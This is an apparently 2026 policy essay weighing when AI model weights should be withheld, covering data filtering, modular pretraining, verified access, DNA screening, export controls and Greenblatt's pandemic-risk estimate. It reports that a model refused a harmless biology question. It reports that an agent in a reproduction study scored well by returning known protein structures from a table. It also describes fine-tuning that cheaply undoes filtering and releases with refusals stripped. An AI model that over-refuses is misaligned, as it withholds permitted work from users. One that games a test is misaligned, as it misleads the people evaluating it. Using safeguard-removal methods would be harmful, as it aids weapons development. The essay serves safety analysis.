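The agency also said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. This suggests that many victims lacked basic security and would have gained little from a few more months' notice. Three weeks earlier, British officials had said experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses while defenders were busy with new ones.

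### Whether access helps attackers or defenders more

The July dispute over open weights was partly about who gains more from access. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, took the companies' letter to mean that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he doubted that claim.

Experience with software partly supports each side. Defenders can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and a single repair can protect millions of users. But an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has failed to fix. Attackers can also let an AI agent act freely, since a failed attempt does them little harm, while a faulty automatic defence could shut down a hospital's network. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* agrees that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though it says they can still do a lot with it. David Chismon, a senior technologist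 at the agency, expects AI to favour attackers at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The case for broad access is strongest when attackers already have an equivalent model, because withholding another one mainly deprives defenders. It is weakest for the first model with a new and dangerous ability, because publishing that model gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day, and an attacker can download it much faster than defenders can repair every vulnerable system. In software, then, it is a reasonable compromise to give defenders a few months' head start and allow wider access later, provided they can use the time.

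Biology is less favourable to defenders than software. A software company can write a repair in days and send it to every user over the internet. To protect people from a new pathogen, scientists have to design a vaccine, test it in people and manufacture it, and health workers then have to give it to most of the population. For this reason, Amodei worries that biology will favour attackers. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The United States authorised the first of these vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating the public took much longer.

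Better models might shorten the design stage, but defenders would still need trials, factories and distribution. They also may not know which virus to prepare for. They can stockpile protective equipment that works against many diseases, but somebody has to pay for it, make it and replace it when it expires. Other safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, act earlier, and some may be quicker to put in place.

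A short delay achieves little when a defence works only once it is complete. Suppose, for example, that a public model adds a 1 percent chance of an engineered pandemic each year until new defences are ready, and that the defences take five years to build. If the developer publishes the model at once, the added risk over the five years is 4.9 percent. If it delays publication by six months and work on the defences starts immediately, the risk is 4.4 percent. Halving the risk would take a delay of about two and a half years.

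Half a percentage point is still a large benefit if the pandemic could kill millions of people, so a short delay can be worthwhile even when defences are slow, although it probably won't solve the problem. Seven months gave a well-run software company time to find and fix many of its worst flaws, but in biology that would only be enough time to start the work.

Nobody has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in helping people make biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. If the lag in biology is similar to the lag in hacking, one developer acting alone can expect to gain about half a year. Defenders might need several years, and gaining that much time would require every developer that reaches the same capability to withhold it.

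## Measures other than withholding a model

Withholding a model keeps it from everyone, including the great majority who would do no harm with it, and may do so for only half a year. It is easier to justify when no milder measure would prevent the same harm. Milder measures can limit what a model knows and who can use it, make it harder for attackers to get the materials they need, and delay other developers in training an equivalent model.

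### Removing dangerous material from training data

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so fine-tuning can undo the refusals cheaply. If the developer instead removes documents on dangerous subjects before pretraining, the model never learns the material, and an attacker has to train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms common in research on biological threats, and about 92 percent of documents passed. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then decided which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. In the strictest version,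 the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Earlier methods had usually failed within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, but filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either.

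The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the information by searching may not need the model much. This is less reassuring for newer models, which can search, read and combine sources by themselves. Filtering will probably protect less as models get better at research. The tests also used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so they don't measure how much filtering would hinder someone in a laboratory.

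Anthropic's own filter had a more modest effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut accuracy on questions about weapons by 33 percent, counting only accuracy above random guessing. On a test where guessing scores 25 percent, for example, a fall from 40 to 35 percent would be a cut of that size. The model kept its useful abilities, but also most of the knowledge the filter was supposed to remove.

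### Filtering protein models

Specialised biological models are a harder case, because developers usually publish their weights and the models are small enough for others to retrain cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a team led by AISI (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on ESM-2, a type of model that reads a protein as a string of letters, one per amino acid, and learns by predicting hidden letters. The team trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

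Filtering harmed the models' performance on viral proteins and little else. In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99 percent as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, which is encouraging for their developers.

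But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. That figure excludes the work of finding suitable data, though most of the relevant protein data is public. The computing cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once and tested its predictions about proteins, not its ability to cause harm.

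The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. The long attack in that study took ten thousand steps, which is a lot by the standards of earlier safeguards, but Maiwald and colleagues calculate that it would cost under $100 today. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, also reports that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models. Developers sometimes cite filtering as a reason they can safely publish weights, but on this evidence it is a weak reason by itself, at least for small models.

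The protein study does support another measure, limiting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly lost ability on those families and couldn't make up for it by learning from others. Such limits could hinder people who want to retrain a model, though they can't remove data that is already public.

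### Training that confines knowledge to removable modules

Filtering gives a developer one model with one fixed set of abilities. If vaccine researchers need a version that understands virology, the developer has to pay for a second training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to avoid this, which the software company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. They add a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. With four subjects, the layer computes

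output = C(h) + m₁M₁(h) + m₂M₂(h) + m₃M₃(h) + m₄M₄(h)

Here h is the layer's input, C is a core that is always on, and each m is 1 if that subject's module M is on and 0 if it is off. The core learns from all general text. The virology module always learns from virology text, but the core does so only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 different models.

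In a test on a model with 800 million weights, the sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject, but producing five versions by filtering took five times the compute. The modular method was also less affected by mistakes in the data. When half of the text had no subject label, filtered models learned the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training, while modular models learned them only as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent.

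Roland and colleagues tested the modules against a much weaker attacker than O'Brien and colleagues did. Their attacker had about half a million tokens of relevant text, roughly 600 times less, and they expect that one with more text could recover part of the knowledge. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may be so closely tied to ordinary science that no method can separate the two.

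If the method works at full scale, a developer could publish weights without the sensitive modules and keep the complete model for approved users. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

### Verified users

OpenAI already uses account controls to give different biologists access to different models. It launched GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug research, for selected American organisations in April 2026, and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved people on secure systems.

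OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the programme's two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and combines an older model with stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires separate approval. A representative has to verify the organisation and explain the intended use, and administrators then decide which of its staff get access. Customers may not build the model into products for outsiders.

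These checks should stop most anonymous novices and make it harder for banned users to return under another name. They are less effective against a trained biologist at a respectable institution. This is a serious gap, because models probably help trained generalists more than novices, and all five of the worrying cases Anthropic disclosed in September involved scientists. Verification therefore has to be combined with monitoring.

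Requiring approval also takes up legitimate users' time, and some of them won't qualify. Laboratories at American universities can apply through a special academic plan, but those elsewhere need a business agreement with OpenAI. Biologists without approval have to use ordinary models, whose safeguards can block harmless work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes giving several models a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist gave the answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85 percent each, ten points more than the older Claude Opus 5's. This was one question and one grader, but the refusal evidently protected nobody, since anyone could get a good answer from an open-weight model.

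Hosting a model also lets its developer keep repairing the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a fault found in an early version before the model's release in November. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported the fault, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. When switched on, the filters had blocked these requests, so the fault would have mattered most if they had failed.

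### Delayed, smaller and filtered releases

A developer that intends to publish weights can get part of this benefit by waiting. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing, according to Transformer. If the developer offers the model as a service in the meantime, it can also learn how people try to misuse it. A delay of weeks is enough to find some faults, but it doesn't stop people from modifying the weights after release. People have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed.

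Developers can also publish a smaller model or leave some data out of its training. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, trained protein models with up to 98 billion weights but published one with 1.4 billion, called ESM3-open. Maiwald and colleagues note that it also left a large set of viral proteins out of that model's training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, published its weights but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Such exclusions matter little to most biologists, but they make the models less useful to people who study those viruses.

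The same article in Transformer suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. To avoid a leak like LLaMA 1's, approved users would have to run the model on secured machines, which is close to using a hosted service.

Some developers publish a paper about a biological tool but keep the tool private to protect its commercial value or limit misuse, as the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains. AI agents are making this secrecy less effective. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the training data for three tools and either the abstract or the full paper. The agents had 12 hours, one graphics chip and no internet access. All four matched a private molecule-design tool on its main test, even when given only the abstract. The best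 reproduction of ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein-design program, beat the original by 12.5 percent.

None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. One scored highly by returning known protein structures from a table instead of generating new ones. The agents also had advantages that an outsider might lack, since the researchers supplied the data and some agents may have remembered published code. They also had to reproduce only selected functions. Still, an average attempt cost between $13 and $31. At that price, keeping a simple tool private gives little protection if its developer publishes the method and others can obtain the data.

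### Screening DNA orders

An attacker with a good plan still needs materials such as DNA, which a model can't supply. Many biology projects start with an order for synthetic DNA, which a specialised company makes to the customer's specification. A supplier can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and, if there is a match, checking whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

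Screening also reduces the marginal risk of every model release. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 people a year would try to order DNA for a weapon, and a new model raises that to 15. If screening stops 80 percent of them, the number who succeed rises from two to three, so the model adds one successful order instead of five. The benefit shrinks if the model also helps people get past the screening.

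AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a protein so that its sequence no longer closely resembles the original. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs that their makers had recently updated to deal with this. Two could reliably detect redesigned sequences even in fragments of 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), which exceeds the standard in the American screening framework. Upgraded versions of the other two also performed better. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still considers it urgent to develop methods that rely less on comparing sequences.

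The rules on screening are weaker than the screening software. The White House's 2024 framework tied federal research funding to buying only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and to make screening easier to verify. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. Under rules like these, private customers can still buy from any supplier that doesn't screen. A universal requirement would close much of that gap, but suppliers would have to pay for software and staff, and some legitimate customers would wait longer for their orders.

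### Preparing for pandemics

If an attacker gets past every other barrier, the damage depends on how soon people notice the outbreak and how well they can protect themselves. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats. Up to £300 million in public money and company commitments will support it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

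Such spending also helps against natural pandemics, so it can be worthwhile even if nobody uses AI to make a weapon. But it is a poor substitute for the other measures in the short run, because the defences take years to build and even a well-prepared country could suffer many deaths before they took effect.

### Controls on chips and distillation

Governments can also try to slow the training of equivalent models. Amodei supports chip controls because, he argues, China makes few advanced chips itself, and without American ones its developers can't train more powerful models than American developers can. He would stop sales to China of these chips and the equipment to make them, and act against smuggling. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls limit Chinese companies' compute but did not stop DeepSeek, because developers can make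 up for scarce chips with better algorithms.

Both claims can be true. By the earlier formula, a follower's waiting time depends on the logarithm of its shortfall in resources. If a control divides a follower's compute by k, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the extra delay in years is

extra delay = ln k ÷ ln g

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, halving a follower's compute delays it by about 4.6 months, and cutting its compute to a fifth delays it by about 11. If they improve by only 2.5 times a year, the delays are about 9 and 21 months. Chip controls can therefore delay a follower usefully, but better algorithms eventually make up for any fixed shortage of compute.

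Followers can make up part of the shortage by distillation, so Amodei also wants to stop industrial-scale distillation. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, blocking it delays the follower by about seven months, by the same formula. A developer can look for customers who collect answers on an industrial scale and close their accounts, though those customers may buy access again through resellers. The checks can also inconvenience a start-up that wants to train a small, harmless model.

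Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of a double standard for treating American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use but calling Chinese companies' training on American models' answers a malicious attack. This is a good objection to the claim that distillation is plainly theft. It matters less to the safety argument, which depends on whether blocking distillation slows the spread of dangerous abilities.

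### Where export controls can work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a Lawfare analysis from September, argues that controls can still work after developers publish weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are a plausible chokepoint because somebody has to make, ship and install them. A hosted model is another because its developer can see and close accounts. Published weights are not, because anyone can copy the file. A US rule from January 2025 on exporting the weights of some closed models exempted published weights, and the next administration abandoned the rule that May.

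A badly designed control can do a lot of damage even at a real chokepoint. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June barred foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States, unless Anthropic obtained a licence. Khawam reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers, including Americans.

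Export controls on open-weight models would have a similar problem. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access but do little about foreign risks or misuse at home. Another Just Security article points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would probably turn to Chinese models. Broad controls may also lead allied and neutral countries to develop their own alternatives, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

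Controls can block harmless developers. This is a strong objection to limits on published models, because nearly everyone who adapts one has a legitimate purpose. It is a weaker objection to limits on very large chip purchases, because adapting a model takes far fewer chips than training one at the frontier. But chip controls apply by country, whatever the buyer intends, so they can also stop a Chinese hospital or university from training a large model for medicine.

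In biology, too, rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from them, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*.

### After another developer publishes an equivalent model

A developer can filter its own model, verify its users and keep the weights private. If another developer then publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, these measures differ greatly in how effective they remain.

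| Measure | Effect once an equivalent model is public |
|---|---|
| Filtering or removable modules | Almost none, because attackers can choose the unfiltered model |
| Verified access | Little, because it covers only people who still use the hosted model |
| Delayed, smaller or filtered release | Almost none at that level of ability |
| Distillation controls | Can slow the next model, but developers can now distil the public one freely |
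| Chip controls | Can slow the next model and limit how many copies some users can run |
| Screening of DNA orders | Continues to work whichever model the attacker uses |
| Preparation for pandemics | Continues to work whichever model the attacker uses |

Measures on the physical path are therefore the most dependable when many developers can train a dangerous model. They are also the least complete today, so filtering and verified access are still worth having while no equally capable model is available without them. Governments could use that time to extend screening to every supplier, which needs new rules and inspections but much less construction than a vaccine programme.

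Filtering could also stay effective for longer if every capable developer did it, including those in China. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government hasn't settled on a policy. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called both for more open-source AI and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

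## Conditions that would justify restricting release

Milder measures can fall short, for example when a developer plans to publish weights and can't remove the dangerous knowledge from them. Whether it should then withhold the model depends on more than how dangerous the model is, since attackers may already have one as good. A developer or government has good reason to restrict release when six conditions hold:

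1. The possible harm is catastrophic.
2. The model adds materially to what people can already get.
3. Its safeguards would not survive release.
4. Defences can't be ready in time.
5. The restriction would delay access appreciably.
6. The restriction costs less than the harm it avoids.

If one of them clearly fails, a milder measure or none at all is usually better.

### What each condition requires

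The first condition limits restriction to harms too severe for a society to learn about by experience. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. That threshold is suitable for a duty to report, but withholding a model from everyone should require a potential harm closer in scale to a pandemic. Nonconsensual sexual images would not meet the condition, and laws aimed at those images are a better remedy.

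Developers should test the second condition in the dangerous field itself, because a model's general ranking can understate what it adds there, as GLM-5.2's did for hacking. They should compare the model with what was available on a fixed past date as well as with today's models.

Whether the third condition is met depends on how the developer releases the model, because safeguards on a hosted service are lost when the weights are published. The case for shutting down a service is therefore much weaker than the case for withholding the same model's weights.

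The fourth and fifth conditions compare two periods, the time defenders need and the time a restriction provides. A short delay may look pointless, but its costs are short too. Suppose a restriction avoids harm worth h a year, costs lawful users c a year, and has a one-off cost of F for setting it up and disrupting people's work. Over a delay of D years,

net benefit = D × (h − c) − F

so the restriction is worthwhile if D is greater than F ÷ (h − c). With invented values of $30 billion for h, $6 billion for c and $4 billion for F, any delay over two months would pay for itself. Work on defences during the delay makes it worth more than the formula implies. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent, D is close to zero and the restriction achieves almost nothing.

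If the developer still offers the model as a service, the sixth condition should count only the loss of what the weights would have added, such as privacy, low prices, freedom to modify the model and independence from one supplier. It is easy to overstate this loss by counting the model's whole value. The loss is still real, and it falls on many people who would never have misused the model.

Nobody will know all six answers with confidence. Because nobody can take back published weights, serious doubt about a catastrophic capability is a reason to wait and test. The developer should also state what evidence would end the wait, because otherwise a temporary hold can easily become permanent.

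### Three models

The table applies the test to the weights of three kinds of model.

| Condition | Ordinary frontier-equivalent model | Model strong at cyberattack | Model that lets amateurs make biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | No | Possible, though victims can repair most damage | Yes |
| Material addition | Small | Large for the first at its level | Large for the first at its level |
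| Safeguards lost | Yes, but they prevent little | Yes | Yes |
| Defences late | No | By months for some organisations, longer for others | By years |
| Appreciable delay | Four months or more | Four to seven months | Unknown, perhaps half a year |
| Costs below harm avoided | No | Probably, for a short delay | Probably |
| Decision | Publish | Let defenders use it first, then publish | Withhold |

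An ordinary model does not meet the first condition for restricting release, no matter how close it is to the frontier or how many companies could train it. Its developer still has to test it to find out that it is ordinary.

The risk of cyberattacks is the hardest case to judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability was a reason to delay its release, but GLM-5.3 was already nearly as capable, and the attacks that British officials were then seeing didn't need such a strong model. A pause of a few months, with free access for maintainers of widely used software, would have been reasonable, but an indefinite ban would not have been.

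A restriction can also cover a single subject. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, after reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Breaking a common encryption method would expose systems everywhere, and replacing the method takes years, so the first and fourth conditions hold. The ban burdens customers little because they can use Claude for everything else. Anthropic can impose it only because Claude is a hosted model.

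Whether biological risk justifies restricting a model's release depends on a capability that nobody has shown any published model has. In 2025, the best laboratory trial found no significant gain for novices, but later models are better. The practical question is therefore how large the risk would have to be to justify withholding the weights.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model significantly helped people with basic technical training to make and use biological and similar weapons. Shortly afterwards, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that if models with that ability were available with open weights, they would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty.

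Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a severe pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1 percent. At exactly 0.1 percent,

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

This is a minimum, because he put the increase higher than that and because pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme outbreaks contribute much of the average. He gave no full breakdown, but two scenarios could together account for his total. A 0.15 percent annual chance of 30 million deaths contributes 45,000 expected deaths a year, and a further 0.02 percent chance of 300 million deaths contributes 60,000, for a total of 105,000. More than half of that would come from an event with a one in 5,000 chance of happening in any year. Greenblatt also worried that one well-publicised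 attack could inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings.

In almost every year the actual number of deaths would be zero. If the yearly chance of such a pandemic is 0.17 percent, the chance of a decade without one is about 98 percent. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

Greenblatt valued a life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to account for the wider economic damage of pandemics, which puts the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He estimated that to offset this, open weights would have to raise GDP by around 0.1 to 1 percent more than offering the same models only as services, and he doubted that they would.

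He compared a world with open-weight models at this level to a baseline world that has none and whose closed models have good safeguards. The figure of 100,000 deaths therefore covers all such open-weight models together, so the developer of the tenth one can't prevent that many deaths by keeping it private.

### How the answer changes with each input

The next table starts from the simple calculation of 30,000 deaths and changes one input at a time. It counts only the deaths that would not have happened without the release.

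| Change | Expected deaths in the first year due to the release |
|---|---|
| None | 30,000 |
| Added chance is 0.01 percent | 3,000 |
| Added chance is 1 percent | 300,000 |
| Pandemic kills 3 million | 3,000 |
| Pandemic kills 300 million | 300,000 |
| DNA screening stops 80 percent of attempts | 6,000 |
| A rival publishes an equivalent after six months | 15,000 |
| An equivalent is already public | Close to zero |

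The added chance of a pandemic is the hardest input to estimate. It depends on how much a model helps and on how many fairly competent people would try to cause one. Trials can measure the help but not the number of people, which Greenblatt named as a major source of his uncertainty.

The decision also depends on what open weights are worth. Suppose a restriction lasts six months, a life is worth $5 million and the pandemic would kill 30 million people. If lawful users would lose $10 billion over those six months, the restriction is worthwhile when the added yearly chance exceeds

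$10 billion ÷ (0.5 × 30 million × $5 million) ≈ 0.013 percent

That is about one in 7,500, so withholding the weights would be right even if 0.1 percent were seven times too high. If users would lose $100 billion, the threshold rises to 0.13 percent, slightly above the figure in the simple calculation, and the decision is very close. Nobody has a good estimate of that loss. For a single model, it is probably nearer the lower figure, because users would still have the hosted version and every weaker open model. A rule covering all developers would cost users much more.

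### What other forecasters expected

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the current risk at 0.3 percent a year, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts had expected AI to take years to reach that level, but one of OpenAI's models had already done about that well.

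The increase of 1.2 percentage points is far larger than Greenblatt's 0.1, but it is for a much less severe event. If every such epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, the increase would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. It would match Greenblatt's total of 100,000 expected deaths if the average epidemic killed about 8.3 million. Some pandemics are far worse than the minimum, so the two estimates are roughly compatible.

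The survey also supports the milder measures. The median fell to 0.4 percent, almost the original level, when respondents assumed that governments enforced both safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders. Publishing a capable model's weights would make the safeguards largely ineffective and leave screening as the main protection.

These numbers are educated guesses about something that has never happened, so no expert has a record of getting them right. They also predate the models of 2026. But neither source put the added risk near zero, and an added risk of even a fraction of a percent meets the first condition when tens of millions of lives are at stake.

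### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against such releases

Greenblatt estimated 100,000 deaths a year, but he thought people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against open-weight models at this level. He expected the models' benefits to outweigh the deaths because he considered a takeover, in which AI systems permanently escape human control, far more dangerous.

Open weights might reduce that danger by letting safety researchers outside the big companies retrain the models, study versions that don't refuse requests and examine their internal workings. They might also show the public sooner what AI can do, which could help it prepare. He also argued that because open-weight models are popular, opposing them would use up political influence that safety campaigners need for other things.

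This argument depends on how many deaths one expects AI to cause. Greenblatt put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive. A year of open weights would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that total by one part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.2 percent of humanity, the reduction would have to be about one part in 160.

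The argument's main weakness is that one part in 16,000 is far too small to measure. An equally small effect in the other direction would make open weights harmful on both counts. Greenblatt mentioned one such effect, which is that published weights also help outsiders make AI more capable. He thought this was probably bad overall. He acknowledged that the benefits were uncertain and didn't advocate releasing these models. He called publishing such a model a unilateral and aggressive act unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

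Another researcher replied that the safety benefits were smaller than Greenblatt thought, because safety researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They mostly worked with much smaller models, such as a distilled version of R1 (8 billion weights) and Alibaba's QwQ (32 billion). On this view, a developer could publish its best small model, which would give researchers most of what they need, and keep the large one private. It could also filter biology out of the small model at little commercial cost, since people mostly want small models for mathematics or code.

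Others in the exchange pointed out that researchers did use a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, and expected larger models to become more useful as software tools improved. Even if they were right, the reply greatly weakens the case for publishing the largest models. A developer could also give safety researchers deeper access to a closed model, and Greenblatt agreed that this would make open weights much less valuable. Raising public awareness is a weaker reason to publish in late 2026 than in 2025, because AI has become a prominent political issue without anyone publishing a model known to help amateurs make weapons.

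His tolerance had limits. He expected release to become harmful overall once models could do any of the following:

- speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast
- survive, copy themselves and adapt without human help
- significantly accelerate research on new biological weapons

Greenblatt also opposed releases that would reveal important training methods that rivals didn't already know. The third capability corresponds to Anthropic's higher biological threshold, and in June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was close to that threshold. If open-weight models trail in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, an open-weight model could be equally close around the end of 2026. So even if one accepts Greenblatt's reasons for tolerating open release, they may soon stop applying to the strongest models.

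He did want developers that publish such models to evaluate them properly, filter out virology data and argue publicly for better DNA screening. He also supported pressing companies to keep the safety commitments they had made.

### Thresholds that developers set

Most of those commitments are in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer describes how it will test for and respond to severe risks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

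Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define a biological threshold by what a model enables people to do. Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's "High" level are similar. The "Critical" level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people. The threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closest to the six conditions because it includes the resulting harm as well as the model's ability.

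When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add safeguards, but crossing it doesn't by itself bar release. If those safeguards include filters and monitoring, the model has to stay closed.

A framework template by METR (2025), based partly on European and Californian rules, describes how a developer should decide whether to release a model. The developer compares its test results with set levels of risk, checks whether its safeguards are strong enough, and leaves a margin for what it doesn't know. It releases the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Outside experts "may inform" the decision, so the developer can also decide alone.

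*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in AI and other industries, because legislation increasingly refers to these documents. But even an excellent framework binds only the company that wrote it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points out that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

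### Tiered release and mandatory testing

Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how open each release should be by assessing its risks, and allowing wider access to models whose developers can demonstrate safety. They would permit open weights only if there is credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks effectively. They don't consider licence terms enough. Meta's licence forbade military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

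Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Ben Brooks would allow release by default unless somebody shows an unacceptable risk. Neither rule works well for every model. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others, and requiring proof that the smallest is safe would waste time. A better rule would let a developer publish a model until tests find a dangerous ability, and then require the developer to show that the risk is acceptable.

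In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. His proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thought testing would have to be global to work.

OpenAI took a similar position in September, asking Congress for independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The think tank Third Way also wants mandatory review and stresses that it should be predictable and treat every developer equally. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, so their support is partly self-interested, but exempting weaker models would remove much of that advantage.

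Testing achieves little if nobody can act on the results. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), another think tank, criticised a proposal for mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI because CAISI couldn't block deployment. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. The proposal also left "severe risk" undefined.

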